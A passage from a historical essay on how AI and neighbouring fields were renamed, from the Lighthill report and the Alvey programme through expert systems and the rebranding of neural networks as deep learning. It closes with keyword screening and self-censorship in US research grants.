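Many histories describe an earlier AI winter, from about 1974 to 1980. Senator accepts this account, but Haigh doesn't. He cites the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, which grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when one in eleven members of the association belonged to it. Mentions of AI in print also rose through the 1970s, while mentions of cybernetics fell. Haigh thinks DARPA's cuts mainly hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members then wrote the memoirs.

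These figures measure interest rather than funding. Anyone could join SIGART cheaply, including people whose laboratories had just lost a grant, so membership could grow even while leading laboratories were losing funding. Still, Haigh's numbers make a general collapse hard to believe, and they help explain why American researchers kept the name in the 1970s. In 1979 they founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

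The two accounts also differ on when the later AI winter ended. Senator says it was over by the mid-1990s, while Haigh says it lasted two decades. If Haigh is right, researchers had a reason to avoid the name "artificial intelligence" until about 2010.

The first AI winter did happen in Britain. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill published a report that divided the field into three parts: advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and a "bridge" between them that included building robots. He approved of the first two and thought the bridge would fail. *Lighthill 1973 Report*, an introduction to the document, describes a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost ten years among British academics and the research council that funded them.

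In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Donald Michie, who ran the Edinburgh laboratory that Lighthill's report helped to close, gives a bitter account of what followed. He points out that the research council had already commissioned and endorsed a review by its own computing committee, which in 1972 recommended more support for machine intelligence. The council's chairman then, on his own initiative, asked Lighthill for a report. When the funding collapsed, most of the trained researchers went abroad. Michie was hardly neutral, but other British sources agree that the field shrank badly.

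### Britain's intelligent knowledge-based systems

By 1982 British researchers also wanted to respond to Japan. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) records that a research council subcommittee proposed a programme under that name in May, and that a government committee under John Alvey, a British Telecom executive, proposed a larger one in September. The government accepted the idea. Companies and universities worked together in the Alvey Programme, which cost £350 million and had intelligent knowledge-based systems as one of its main branches.

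Everyone involved seems to have known that the phrase meant AI. Georghiou (2018), who spent seven years evaluating the programme, says in *To every thing there is a season* that leading AI academics made up the name to avoid the taint of Lighthill's report. They also found "expert systems" too loose. Georghiou calls the name "possibly one of the most obviously committee-designed terms ever coined". Michie agrees about the motive but blames the name on officials and their academic advisers from outside AI. Georghiou's version fits the dates slightly better, because the research council was using the term before the Alvey committee took it up.

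At the time, American researchers were attracting very large sums under the name their British colleagues were avoiding. The stigma came from a single British report.

The new name confused the managers whose companies the programme needed as partners. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), a British research service for computing managers, told its readers that no topic in computing confused management more than intelligent knowledge-based systems.

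It is harder to tell whether the work changed. The branch covered knowledge-based systems, vision, speech and language, and logic programming, all standard AI topics, which suggests that the academics had only relabelled their subject. But Michie argues that the new name suited some topics better than others. Researchers could present planning as operations research, and logic programming needed no justification. Machine learning was hard to justify without the bridge between computing and psychology that Lighthill had condemned, so it depended on individuals and companies working without government money. Michie had a stake in machine learning and may have exaggerated. But his complaint is specific, and if he is right, a name chosen to disguise the field also affected what got funded.

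The renaming served its main purpose. *Contemporary Cybernetics*, a 1989 note on an evaluation by the consultant Erik Arnold, reports that the programme had been a big success in reviving AI in Britain, where perhaps one university department could do such work when it began. Georghiou's team agreed that it had strengthened academic research, though few British firms were willing or able to exploit the results. This is good but not conclusive evidence that a new name can protect a field, because fear of Japan had made the government more willing to spend and nobody tested whether a proposal for "artificial intelligence" would have failed.

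### Knowledge, rules and data

In the United States, the term "knowledge-based system" had a less political history. The National Research Council reports that some users adopted it because "expert system" overstated what the systems could do. Senator defines it as a broader term that drops the goal of performing as well as a human expert. A system built with the same technology could work at the level of a competent journeyman and still be useful, for example by giving every branch of a company the same advice.

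If people had simply swapped one term for the other after the bust, the titles of papers ought to reflect it. Senator counted titles at a conference, started in 1989, that at first accepted only AI applications already in use:

| Year | Papers | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
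| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The numbers are small, but there is no lasting switch from "expert" to "knowledge". "Knowledge" was more common than "expert" in 1992 and 1993, then became rarer than before. It appeared in 13 of 73 titles in the first three years and in 4 of 51 in the last three, while "expert" fell from 21 to 10. By the mid-1990s most titles used neither word.

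A different group, programmers and software vendors, used the term "business logic" in the 1990s for the rules that govern a company's transactions, such as who may approve a discount. The rules were now part of larger systems. Oracle and other vendors built rule processing into their databases, and it also became central to network security. Building rules into larger systems was probably a better way to use the technology, since Senator concludes that expert systems had reached a dead end partly because they stood alone.

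After learning about XCON, a founder of the Trilogy Development Group built a successful business on software that applied rules and other AI methods to sales and marketing. Inference Corporation's rule language, a descendant of the one behind XCON, influenced a free system written at NASA. Expert systems also survived under their own name. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use, with a North American market of about $250 million a year.

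"Data mining" means searching large databases for useful patterns, such as signs of fraud. Its practitioners used machine learning techniques and did not hide their connection to AI. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence sponsored their annual conference when it began in 1995, and the conference became independent in 1999. The new name described a new problem, because banks and telephone companies had by then collected far more data than anyone had in 1980.

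### Older names and broader ones

"Machine learning" is the most misleading example of a name supposedly used to disguise AI. Some researchers had identified their work by that name, or by "pattern recognition", since the 1950s. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work Haigh draws on, argues that they formed a community largely separate from AI, much of it in engineering schools. Machine learning also appealed to AI researchers after the boom, because a program that learned its own rules would not need knowledge engineers. In 1987 the American AI conference grouped machine learning with knowledge acquisition. Researchers who revived neural networks also used the name, and they had their own reasons for staying away from AI.

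The term "intelligent agent" became popular through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which used the idea as its unifying theme. Since the book had "artificial intelligence" in its title, the term can't have been a way to hide the field. It did accompany a real change in the work. Earlier AI programs had mostly used logic, in which a statement is either true or false. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl of the University of California had shown how to connect beliefs in a network and update their probabilities as evidence came in. Russell and Norvig's agents could then choose the action with the best expected result, even with incomplete information. That brought AI closer to economics and operations research. Meanwhile, software companies borrowed "agent" for programs that would shop or search online on a user's behalf.

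"Informatics" often appears in lists of euphemisms for AI, with less reason than other terms. In 1998 the University of Edinburgh merged its departments of artificial intelligence, cognitive science and computer science into what became its School of Informatics. The name covered all three fields, and in much of Europe it is the ordinary word for computer science. The merger removed the words "artificial intelligence" from the title of one of Britain's most famous AI departments, but it is unclear whether anyone wanted the merger for that reason.

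### Did researchers rename AI to keep their grants?

In the most quoted account, John Markoff reported in the New York Times in October 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (esse_tsyo, 2005), a summary of the article, describes the occasion, a race in which five robot vehicles crossed 132 miles of the Nevada desert, and credits the progress partly to the move from rule-based to probabilistic methods. Two years later The Economist reported that investors disliked the term "voice recognition" because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of products that hadn't worked.

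Both reports are about reputation, and The Economist's is about investors. Senator's account is closer to the familiar story. He writes that during an AI winter, proposals avoid the term and sometimes use invented synonyms, such as "machine intelligence" or "automated cognition", or the names of neighbouring subjects, such as decision support and optimization. He gives no examples of such proposals. His description is believable, but it doesn't show how common the practice was.

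Researchers at universities had little reason to hide that they worked on AI, since AI courses and established professors mostly survived the slump. The subject was also becoming a normal part of a computing degree. In 1988 a task force listed AI and robotics among nine core areas of computer science, and the 1991 model curriculum included them among the ten areas every student should cover. *AI By Any Other Name*, a Dr. Dobb's article, mentions that MIT merged its AI Lab with its Laboratory for Computer Science. The combined laboratory kept "Artificial Intelligence" in its name at a time when the term was supposedly taboo.

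Applicants for grants were in a weaker position, but the funders themselves had changed what they supported. Senator recalls that they favoured specific problems such as image understanding, planning and natural language over general approaches. In the mid-1990s much of DARPA's money for AI came through two programmes, Intelligent Systems and Software, which received about $60 million in 1995, and Intelligent Integration of Information. An applicant for that money who wrote "intelligent systems" was using the funder's term, and might have done the same in a year when AI was popular.

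Funding for specific problems can redirect research in a way that new wording alone does not. In 1991 the robot builder Rodney Brooks complained that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence, and that there was instead "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Researchers may have specialized because the general approaches had not worked, as well as because of funding pressure.

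The label for speech recognition research changed even though nobody renamed the field. In the early 1970s James and Janet Baker joined Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA was funding speech research as part of AI. Most groups there and elsewhere were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. The Bakers instead used statistics, such as how often one word follows another. In 1975 they moved to IBM, where Fred Jelinek's group used similar methods and did not regard its work as AI. IBM had become less interested in AI years before, after an internal report around 1960 argued against broad support for it.

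The Bakers founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and had contracts from 1986 with DARPA, which by then was funding speech research through Strategic Computing. They had moved from an AI programme to a company that didn't call its work AI, then taken funding from an agency that did, while using much the same method throughout. Their 1997 dictation program had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Historians who count speech recognition as AI under another name would need to say when the name changed.

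Some specialists also stayed away because they felt out of place. Researchers committed to symbolic AI, the approach based on logic and explicit rules, dominated societies such as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and found that few were interested. The stigma of the AI winter, which Haigh also mentions, doesn't explain why people would turn down a committee seat when the field was recovering. That same year IBM presented Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as artificial intelligence. Watson's methods drew a good deal on the statistical tradition, which IBM had once avoided calling AI.

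### What was forgotten

Michie most regretted the loss of a finding from psychology that people may become unable to describe a skill as they master it and it becomes automatic. A knowledge engineer who relies on interviews will therefore get only the part of the skill that the expert can put into words, and will have to keep patching the gaps. Michie's alternative was rule induction, in which a program examines many examples of an expert's decisions and works out rules that would produce them. A German company called Brainware used this method to build a system for Siemens with more than 30,000 rules, which Michie thought would have been impossible using interviews.

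He blamed Lighthill, whose report had separated engineers from psychologists, and saw the Alvey programme's new vocabulary as a continuation of the split. That can't be the whole explanation, because American and Japanese engineers made the same mistake and nobody had forced them to separate the fields. In the early 1970s, Feigenbaum's own group at Stanford had written Meta-Dendral, a program that worked out chemical rules from data. The method didn't become the standard way to build expert systems there either, because interviews were easier to explain and sell.

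In MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence* (2009), the psychologist Steven Pinker said that since the 1980s people had concentrated on getting software to market, whether or not it illuminated the mind. He thought the decline of theoretical AI had left the sciences of the mind short of theory. Schank had raised a similar worry in 1984, during the boom. Commercial success had begun to draw people away from basic questions before the bust gave them a reason to change the field's name.

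Senator worries that today's AI researchers know very little about the expert-system years, and wants them to learn from them. He advises them to make measured claims, to start from a customer's problem instead of the technology, and to expect even a very good technique to become one component of larger systems. He counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the American AI conference in 2022, and 264 in 2025. In 1982, nine titles had mentioned experts or expert systems. The conferences of the 1980s were much smaller, so these counts overstate the difference in enthusiasm, though it is probably still large.

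Senator sees three ways for the present boom to end: disillusionment, a slow deflation as the technology becomes an ordinary useful tool, or an "explosion" in which it meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He thinks slow deflation is the most likely. The parallel with expert systems is weak on the most important point, because the cost of writing and maintaining rules by hand ruined them, whereas language models learn from text. AI has also advanced so far since Senator wrote that an explosion now looks much more likely than he allowed.

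His advice about claims is good in any case, and it was not new. Drew McDermott told the same association's conference in 1984 that AI researchers could prevent a winter "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The association's magazine printed the remark under the field's own name.

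## Neural networks, connectionism and deep learning, 1958 to 2018

Neural networks lost favour well before expert systems did, and they came back under a new name more than once. People who built them, or who used the same mathematics, have described their work as perceptrons, adaptive filters, pattern recognition, connectionism and deep learning. The method changed fairly slowly over those sixty years, and some researchers have talked openly about the names, so the effects of renaming are easier to identify here than with expert systems.

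### The perceptron

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples to sort patterns. The US military paid for the best-known version, the Mark I, as an experiment in image recognition. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the machine had a 400-pixel camera and a layer of 512 adjustable weights that drove eight outputs. A weight sets how much one signal counts towards an answer. During training the machine strengthened some weights and weakened others so that its answers fitted the examples better.

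Each output unit multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is greater than some threshold. This is enough for many tasks, but not for the rule called exclusive-or. Staircase lamps often follow this rule, with a switch at each end and the lamp on when exactly one of the two switches is up.

Suppose the unit gives the downstairs switch a weight of *a* and the upstairs switch a weight of *b*, counts a raised switch as 1 and a lowered one as 0, and lights the lamp when the total is greater than a threshold *t*. With both switches down the total is 0 and the lamp must be off, so *t* can't be negative. With only one switch up the lamp must be on, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*. So any weights that work in the first three cases also light the lamp when both switches are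 up, even though it should be off.

A network with an extra layer of two units between the switches and the lamp can turn the lamp on when exactly one switch is up and keep it off otherwise. One unit responds when at least one switch is up, and the other responds only when both are. The lamp's unit adds the first unit's signal and subtracts the second's, so when both switches are up the signals cancel and the lamp stays off. Researchers call the two middle units hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs.

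Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of single-layer machines in *Perceptrons* (1969). A person can set the weights of two hidden units by hand, but a useful network needs far more units and has to learn the weights itself. Many researchers had tried and failed to find a good way for networks to do this, according to the University of Waterloo lecture notes *A brief history of deep learning*. After the book was published, most people in the field lost faith in neural networks.

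Jürgen Schmidhuber, who runs a neural network group in Lugano, finds it surprising in hindsight that *Perceptrons*, a book about machines with one layer, discouraged neural network research. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) he points out that others had been working on learning in deeper networks since 1965. Other factors also discouraged this work. Haigh notes that by the mid-1970s Rosenblatt was dead, and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had made symbol processing central to AI.

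Around 1980 Yann LeCun, then an engineering student in France, read a printed debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. Papert, arguing on Piaget's side, praised the perceptron's ability to learn, ten years after he co-wrote the book that LeCun blames for killing research on it. LeCun told Tom Mitchell on the history podcast *Machine Learning* that he then spent his free Wednesday afternoons in a library and found that almost nobody outside Japan still worked on such machines. He learned from the literature of the 1960s that researchers had wanted a way to train several layers but had not found one.

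### Adaptive filters and pattern recognition

LeCun said of the perceptron researchers of the late 1960s, "They kept working on the same stuff. They just changed the name." Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had built a learning machine much like the perceptron, called his subject adaptive filters. Others called theirs statistical pattern recognition, a name LeCun thinks sounded more serious.

LeCun was a child at the time, so his account is second-hand, and it is tidier than what happened. Pattern recognition was already an established name in engineering schools, so some perceptron researchers probably just adopted it. The methods survived, and adaptive filters became essential to modems and mobile phones. LeCun's "Bible" as a graduate student was Richard Duda and Peter Hart's pattern recognition textbook, whose first part he regards as descended from the perceptron.

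The methods survived better than the ambition, as people stopped claiming that perceptrons were a path to AI. Most work under the new names was about classifying things by features that people had chosen, whereas LeCun wanted machines to learn the features too. By the early 1980s, "structural" methods had also become fashionable in pattern recognition. These turned an image into a string of symbols and checked the string against a grammar, and LeCun considers them largely a failure. Engineers had kept the mathematics of a single layer, but LeCun had to go back to the older papers for the idea of training several.

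### Back-propagation and connectionism

Back-propagation finally provided a way to train hidden units. These units are hard to train because their correct outputs are unknown. The examples give the right output only for the whole network, and a hidden unit's signal passes through other units before it affects that output.

Back-propagation calculates how each weight in a network affects the error, using one run forwards and one backwards. Changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network to see whether the result improved would also work, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs for each small step. In back-propagation, the program feeds in an example, lets the signals pass through the layers, and measures the error at the output. It then works back from the output, using what it has calculated for one layer to calculate the layer before. A hidden unit's share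 of the error depends on how strongly it is connected to each unit it feeds, how much of the error those units are responsible for, and how sensitive the hidden unit is to a small change in its own input. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process over many examples.

This works only if the units respond smoothly. LeCun thinks researchers of the 1960s missed the method mainly because their units were either on or off. A tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on such a unit, so the program can't tell how to adjust the weight.

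The people who made back-propagation famous worked mostly in psychology. Geoffrey Hinton went to Edinburgh as a graduate student to work on neural networks with Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who switched to symbolic AI around the time Hinton arrived. Hinton told Mitchell that they argued about it for five years. He says Britain had room for only one ideology. His doctorate is in artificial intelligence, but he found his allies among psychologists at the University of California at San Diego, especially David Rumelhart, who did not dismiss neural networks as nonsense.

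Researchers in this circle called their approach connectionism, because such a system stores its knowledge in the connections. It belonged more to cognitive science than to computing. Haigh argues that AI's narrowing to symbolic methods made room for cognitive science and drove connectionism out of most computer science departments, but did not end it. In 1986 Rumelhart and James McClelland published two volumes on "parallel distributed processing", and Carnegie Mellon held a connectionist summer school, where LeCun, still a student, presented his own early version of back-propagation. Hinton had withdrawn as an author of the books at the last minute because he had decided that back-propagation was a silly idea and that another kind of network, the Boltzmann machine, was the future.

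Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in *Nature* the same year. Hinton says one experiment in the paper won over the referees. He turned two family trees into 112 statements, each made of a person, a relationship and another person. He trained a small network on 104 of them to predict the last item from the other two, and kept the other eight for testing. The network represented each person by six numbers, whose meanings were not set in advance. Hinton found that after training they stood for features such as the person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. He now calls the network a tiny language model, since large ones also learn by predicting the next word.

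In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Hinton said that psychologists were interested in a program that could learn its own representations. He added that the machine learning community later lost interest in back-propagation. Connectionism was therefore the name of a theory about the mind that used the same mathematics as neural networks, rather than a disguise for them. It gave neural network research a place in psychology that did not depend on success in engineering contests.

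### How the textbooks changed

Haigh found that AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks by the time AI became a standard part of computing degrees in the 1980s. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook brought them back, with one chapter out of 27. In between, even specialists forgot that neural networks had been part of early AI. As a student at Manchester in 1994, Haigh helped to write a profile of the university's AI group. Its professor, David Brée, listed three "islands of success" in AI and called neural networks the most recent. Haigh was startled when he reread this thirty years later, because by then he knew that the Dartmouth proposal had included neural networks.

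Manchester's two neural network specialists had backgrounds in electrical engineering and physics. One of their colleagues was so devoted to logic that he thought AI should stand for "automated inference". Neural networks were new to such a department, so it could easily have treated them as new in general.

### A conference outlives its subject

The new community also needed somewhere to publish, and the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) began in 1987. By the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI meeting. It kept the word "neural" in its name even during the decade or so when its reviewers had little interest in neural networks.

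LeCun traces the change partly to a workshop that neural network researchers had held every year since 1986 in Snowbird, Utah. One year they invited specialists in Bayesian networks, the probabilistic networks developed by Judea Pearl. Researchers had mostly built these by hand, but the two groups worked out how to train them, and they became very popular. LeCun's colleagues in his group at Bell Labs developed another rival, the support vector machine, which had a more satisfying mathematical theory than neural networks. By the late 1990s, LeCun says, people were mocking neural networks.

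LeCun thinks it was a mistake to neglect neural networks, since they already worked very well and people dropped them only because the theory was unsatisfactory. Hinton remembers it differently. In an interview quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he says that other methods were easier for a novice to use and did as well or better on many problems. If Hinton is right, the researchers who moved on in the 1990s made a reasonable choice given their small datasets and slow computers. LeCun's best evidence is his own work, but that was on a task that suited neural networks unusually well.

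At Bell Labs, LeCun had trained a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image and so can recognise a digit wherever it appears. He used about 7,000 handwritten digits from American zip codes, a set that seemed huge at the time, and within two months he had beaten every earlier result on it. By 1996 the technology was reading cheques in machines made by NCR, a subsidiary of Bell Labs' parent company, AT&T. AT&T then split up, and the engineers who had built the product went to one company while LeCun's researchers stayed with another. The patent on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, he says, nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun then worked on image compression for about five years.

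A company reorganisation scattered the people, the product and the legal rights, although no one had renamed anything. It did more immediate damage to institutional memory than any renaming in this history.

### Deep learning

The revival began with funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, now CIFAR, which had helped to draw Hinton to Toronto with a fellowship in 1987. According to CIFAR (2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme in 2004. It cost about $10 million over ten years, and Hinton directed it until 2013.

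CIFAR did not need a euphemism to fund the programme it launched in 2004, whose title contained the word "neural" at probably the worst time in twenty years to use it. CIFAR later renamed the programme Learning in Machines & Brains and now uses that name for the 2004 launch as well, much as historians of nanotechnology apply the word "nanotechnology" to work that came before it.

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio needed to persuade the other researchers who reviewed their papers. LeCun says they "rebranded" neural networks as deep learning because the older name had become a subject of mockery, and because they wanted to broaden the idea to any learning machine with several nonlinear steps. He says the term has no further meaning. The new name also put their rivals at a disadvantage, because it made methods without many layers sound shallow. LeCun still uses that word for the trainable Bayesian networks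 of the 1990s.

Haigh credits Hinton with the term "deep learning", but LeCun says that none of the researchers involved remembers who came up with it. Schmidhuber has traced earlier uses to a 1986 paper by Rina Dechter and, for neural networks, to Igor Aizenberg and colleagues in 2000. Bengio said in Emerj's *The Rise of Neural Networks and Deep Learning in Our Everyday Lives* that neural networks had gone out of fashion and that reviving them was "the right thing to do". Hinton attributes the revival to better hardware, more data and slightly better techniques.

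At first the new name referred to a new technique. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time. The lowest layer learned simple patterns that occurred more often than chance would predict, such as edges in images, without using labels for what the images showed. Each later layer learned combinations of the patterns below it. Back-propagation then only had to make small corrections. LeCun said the whole group was "obsessed" with this preliminary training, but it turned out to be unnecessary. With a different kind of unit and a few other adjustments, researchers could train a deep network from start to finish with back-propagation, roughly as LeCun had done in 1989. The name stayed in use after researchers dropped the technique that had distinguished deep learning from the old neural networks.

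In 2007 the three proposed a workshop on deep learning at NIPS, and the organisers turned it down. They held a "pirate" workshop anyway, funded by CIFAR, and hundreds of people came. LeCun dates the rebirth of the field to that meeting. Afterwards, enough people were interested that a paper sent to a machine learning conference had some chance of reaching a sympathetic reviewer. He doesn't say why the organisers refused, and conferences turn down workshops for many reasons, but the refusal is striking because NIPS stands for Neural Information Processing Systems.

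The new name helped much less outside machine learning. In 2011 LeCun's group submitted a paper to the main computer vision conference on a convolutional network that labelled every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belonged to. The network was as accurate as the best existing systems and fifty times faster than the closest competitor. All three reviews were extremely negative. The reviewers' questions included why anyone would learn features that could be designed by hand. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference instead. Bengio has said that he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on neural networks.

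A contest changed people's minds. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered ImageNet, in which programs had to identify the objects in photographs, with five guesses per picture. The best vision systems had levelled off at an error rate of about 25%, and the Toronto network's was about 15 or 16%. Hinton says that some of his most vigorous opponents looked at the figures and told him he had been right. LeCun likes to say that the vision conference rejected any paper that used neural networks in 2012, and any that didn't by 2014. He is exaggerating, but he also told Communications of the ACM that experimental results had convinced people where theorems had not, and he didn't mention the field's new name as a reason.

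I think the name "deep learning" mattered most between 2006 and 2012, when it gave a small, scattered group with few successes a shared label and a workshop to attend. With CIFAR's support, the group might have managed as well if it had kept the name "neural networks", but it would have had a harder time with reviewers.

### Two families of citations

After 2012 the companies hiring these researchers began to call their work artificial intelligence, a name many neural network specialists had avoided. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) argues that deep learning is a revival of the adaptive machines of cybernetics, not a straightforward descendant of AI, because the symbolic camp had long mocked and excluded it.

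To test the idea, they searched Web of Science, a large index of scientific papers, in February 2018. One search collected 106,278 "connectionist" publications, using terms such as "perceptron", "deep learning" and "Boltzmann machine". Another collected 65,522 "symbolic" ones, using terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp". For each period, they counted the publications in each group that other papers cited, adjusted for the growth of the index, and plotted the ratio of the two counts.

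They also mapped the 100 authors cited most in 27,656 papers that mentioned "artificial intelligence", linking two authors if papers often cited them together. A clustering program found two tight groups, which they interpreted as the two traditions. This fits what Hinton and LeCun remember. The map can't show hostility, however, because specialists in different techniques normally cite different people, so two friendly fields might produce the same map.

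For a study of names, the larger problem is the choice of search terms. The connectionist search leaves out "connectionism" itself, as well as "pattern recognition" and "adaptive filter". It would miss a 1975 paper by one of the engineers who, in LeCun's account, carried on the perceptron work under a new name, or a psychologist's 1988 paper on a "connectionist model", unless the paper also used one of the listed terms. The symbolic search includes too much, because "minimax" and "search tree" are common in statistics and ordinary programming. Both faults make neural networks look weaker before 2000 than they were, though it is unclear by how much. The rise of deep learning is too steep for better search terms to remove, but researchers may have been using other words in some of the years when the tradition seems to disappear.

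### Credit for back-propagation

The bitterest argument about references is over who invented back-propagation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of techniques for computing how a program's output depends on its inputs, reports that control engineers understood the basic method in the 1960s. In 1970 a Finnish master's student, Seppo Linnainmaa, described its modern, efficient form and included working code, but did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos set the method out more formally in his 1974 doctoral thesis and, according to Schmidhuber, first applied the efficient version to neural networks in 1981. David Parker reinvented it in 1985. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery itself, and hardly anyone appreciated Werbos's work until Parker came across it.

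Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* responds to a review of deep learning that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published in *Nature* in 2015. "Conspiracy" was the three men's own joke about their years as outcasts. Schmidhuber complains that they "heavily cite each other" and fail to credit earlier researchers. He thinks machine learning should give credit the way mathematics does, where the inventor of a method is credited for inventing it and the populariser for popularising it, and where anyone who reinvents something acknowledges the earlier work on learning of it.

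Schmidhuber has a stake in this, since he considers his own group's work neglected. Hinton has still met much of the demand. In the 2018 interview he confirmed that many people had invented back-propagation before his 1986 paper, and he told Mitchell, "we didn't invent it". He still claims that his group showed it could learn useful representations, which neither Linnainmaa nor the control engineers had tried to show. In the same conversation Hinton described using "fast weights", a kind of temporary connection, in 1973, then remarked that he should say Schmidhuber invented them in the 1990s. He was presumably teasing, but he had a point, because others can hardly cite a method they don't know about.

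The neglect of early work on backpropagation did not begin with a change of name. Linnainmaa's thesis was hard for neural network researchers to find because it belonged to another subject, and Werbos published nothing on the neural network version until the early 1980s. By then few people were looking for it, since AI had excluded neural networks and its textbooks had dropped them. Neural network researchers had never taken up this earlier work, so they had no references to abandon. As a result, LeCun, Parker and Rumelhart's group each spent time in the 1980s working out a method that had been in print, under other names and for other purposes, for more than ten years.

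Calling the field deep learning may have made the gap harder to close, because a newcomer who began with the 2015 review would have learned the history as its three authors told it. But the gap already existed in 1986, twenty years before they adopted the name, and Schmidhuber's 2014 survey, which covers the 1960s and 1970s at length, was also a history of "deep learning".

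## Politically sensitive words in US research grants, 2003 to 2026

Neural network researchers adopted the name "deep learning" partly to win over sceptical reviewers. American scientists who study sex, race or climate have had to worry about politicians and officials as well as reviewers, and some of those politicians and officials search grant records for particular words. Federal agencies publish the titles and abstracts of the grants they fund, so anyone can count the words and see how the wording has changed. These counts are the best available measurements of scientists changing their words for a patron, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the scientists' research changed too.

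### The 2003 list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. One dealt with the sexuality of ageing men and another with undocumented Asian sex workers. "Who thinks up this stuff?" he asked. The amendment failed by two votes.

That October, Republican members of Congress asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to justify those five grants and five more. The next day a committee staffer meant to send Zerhouni's office the list of ten, but sent the wrong document. It named more than 250 grants and 157 researchers, most of whom studied sexual behaviour or drug use. Republicans apologised for the mistake and told the NIH to disregard the document. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written it. Zerhouni had every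 grant reviewed anyway and defended the research to Congress in January 2004, and nobody lost funding.

To find out whether the scientists had changed their behaviour anyway, Kempner interviewed 30 of them for about an hour each in 2005 and 2006. She then surveyed all 162 researchers involved, and 82 replied.

About half of those who replied (51%) had removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS", "sexual intercourse" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of later NIH proposals. Most saw this as a way to disguise research they meant to continue. But 24% had changed more than their wording. The abstract of Kempner's paper describes this group as having eliminated entire topics, but in her detailed results, about 14 people (17%) had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and about six (7%) had reframed a study to make it less sensitive.

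One researcher who reframed their work switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health among monogamous married heterosexual couples. Another added abstinence to a study despite believing it had been shown not to work. One researcher who dropped a study had been on a team with a proposal about men who have sex with men. The team only had to revise it in response to reviewers' comments, but they "kind of sat on that".

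Four people made large changes to their careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one left academic research.

Of the scientists, 55% thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes the difference to self-censorship, which made them feel safer. All but eight had already applied to the NIH again, and those she interviewed said only federal grants could pay for studies as large as theirs.

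The study relied on scientists' memories of decisions from two or three years earlier, and it had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. Scientists drop topics for many reasons, and some may blame a political attack for a decision they would have made anyway. Half of the researchers did not answer the survey, and three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data. Others were eager to speak out, so the sample could be biased in either direction. Kempner accepts that she can't prove the controversy caused the changes. Still, it is striking that so many people reported them when the NIH had defended every grant.

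### Lists of flagged words

The pressure that began in 2025 was much stronger, because this time agencies cancelled grants. The first important list of sensitive words appeared on 9 October 2024, according to *US keywords*, a website that collects such lists. It was in a report by the Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee on projects funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of research outside medicine. Republicans were then the minority, and the report had no official force. In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against "gender ideology" and programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economics research, cites news reports that NSF staff began screening active grants in early February with a list that closely followed the Senate report's.

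Many researchers then lost grants because of keyword searches. The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026) reports that in a lawsuit by University of California researchers, federal agencies disclosed that they had relied heavily on such searches. Higher Ed Dive reports that the NIH cancelled an $800,000 grant to study how discrimination affects the health of older gay men because its title contained "structural racism". The NIH cancelled a smaller grant, on dementia among Black women, over the same phrase. It reinstated both after court orders.

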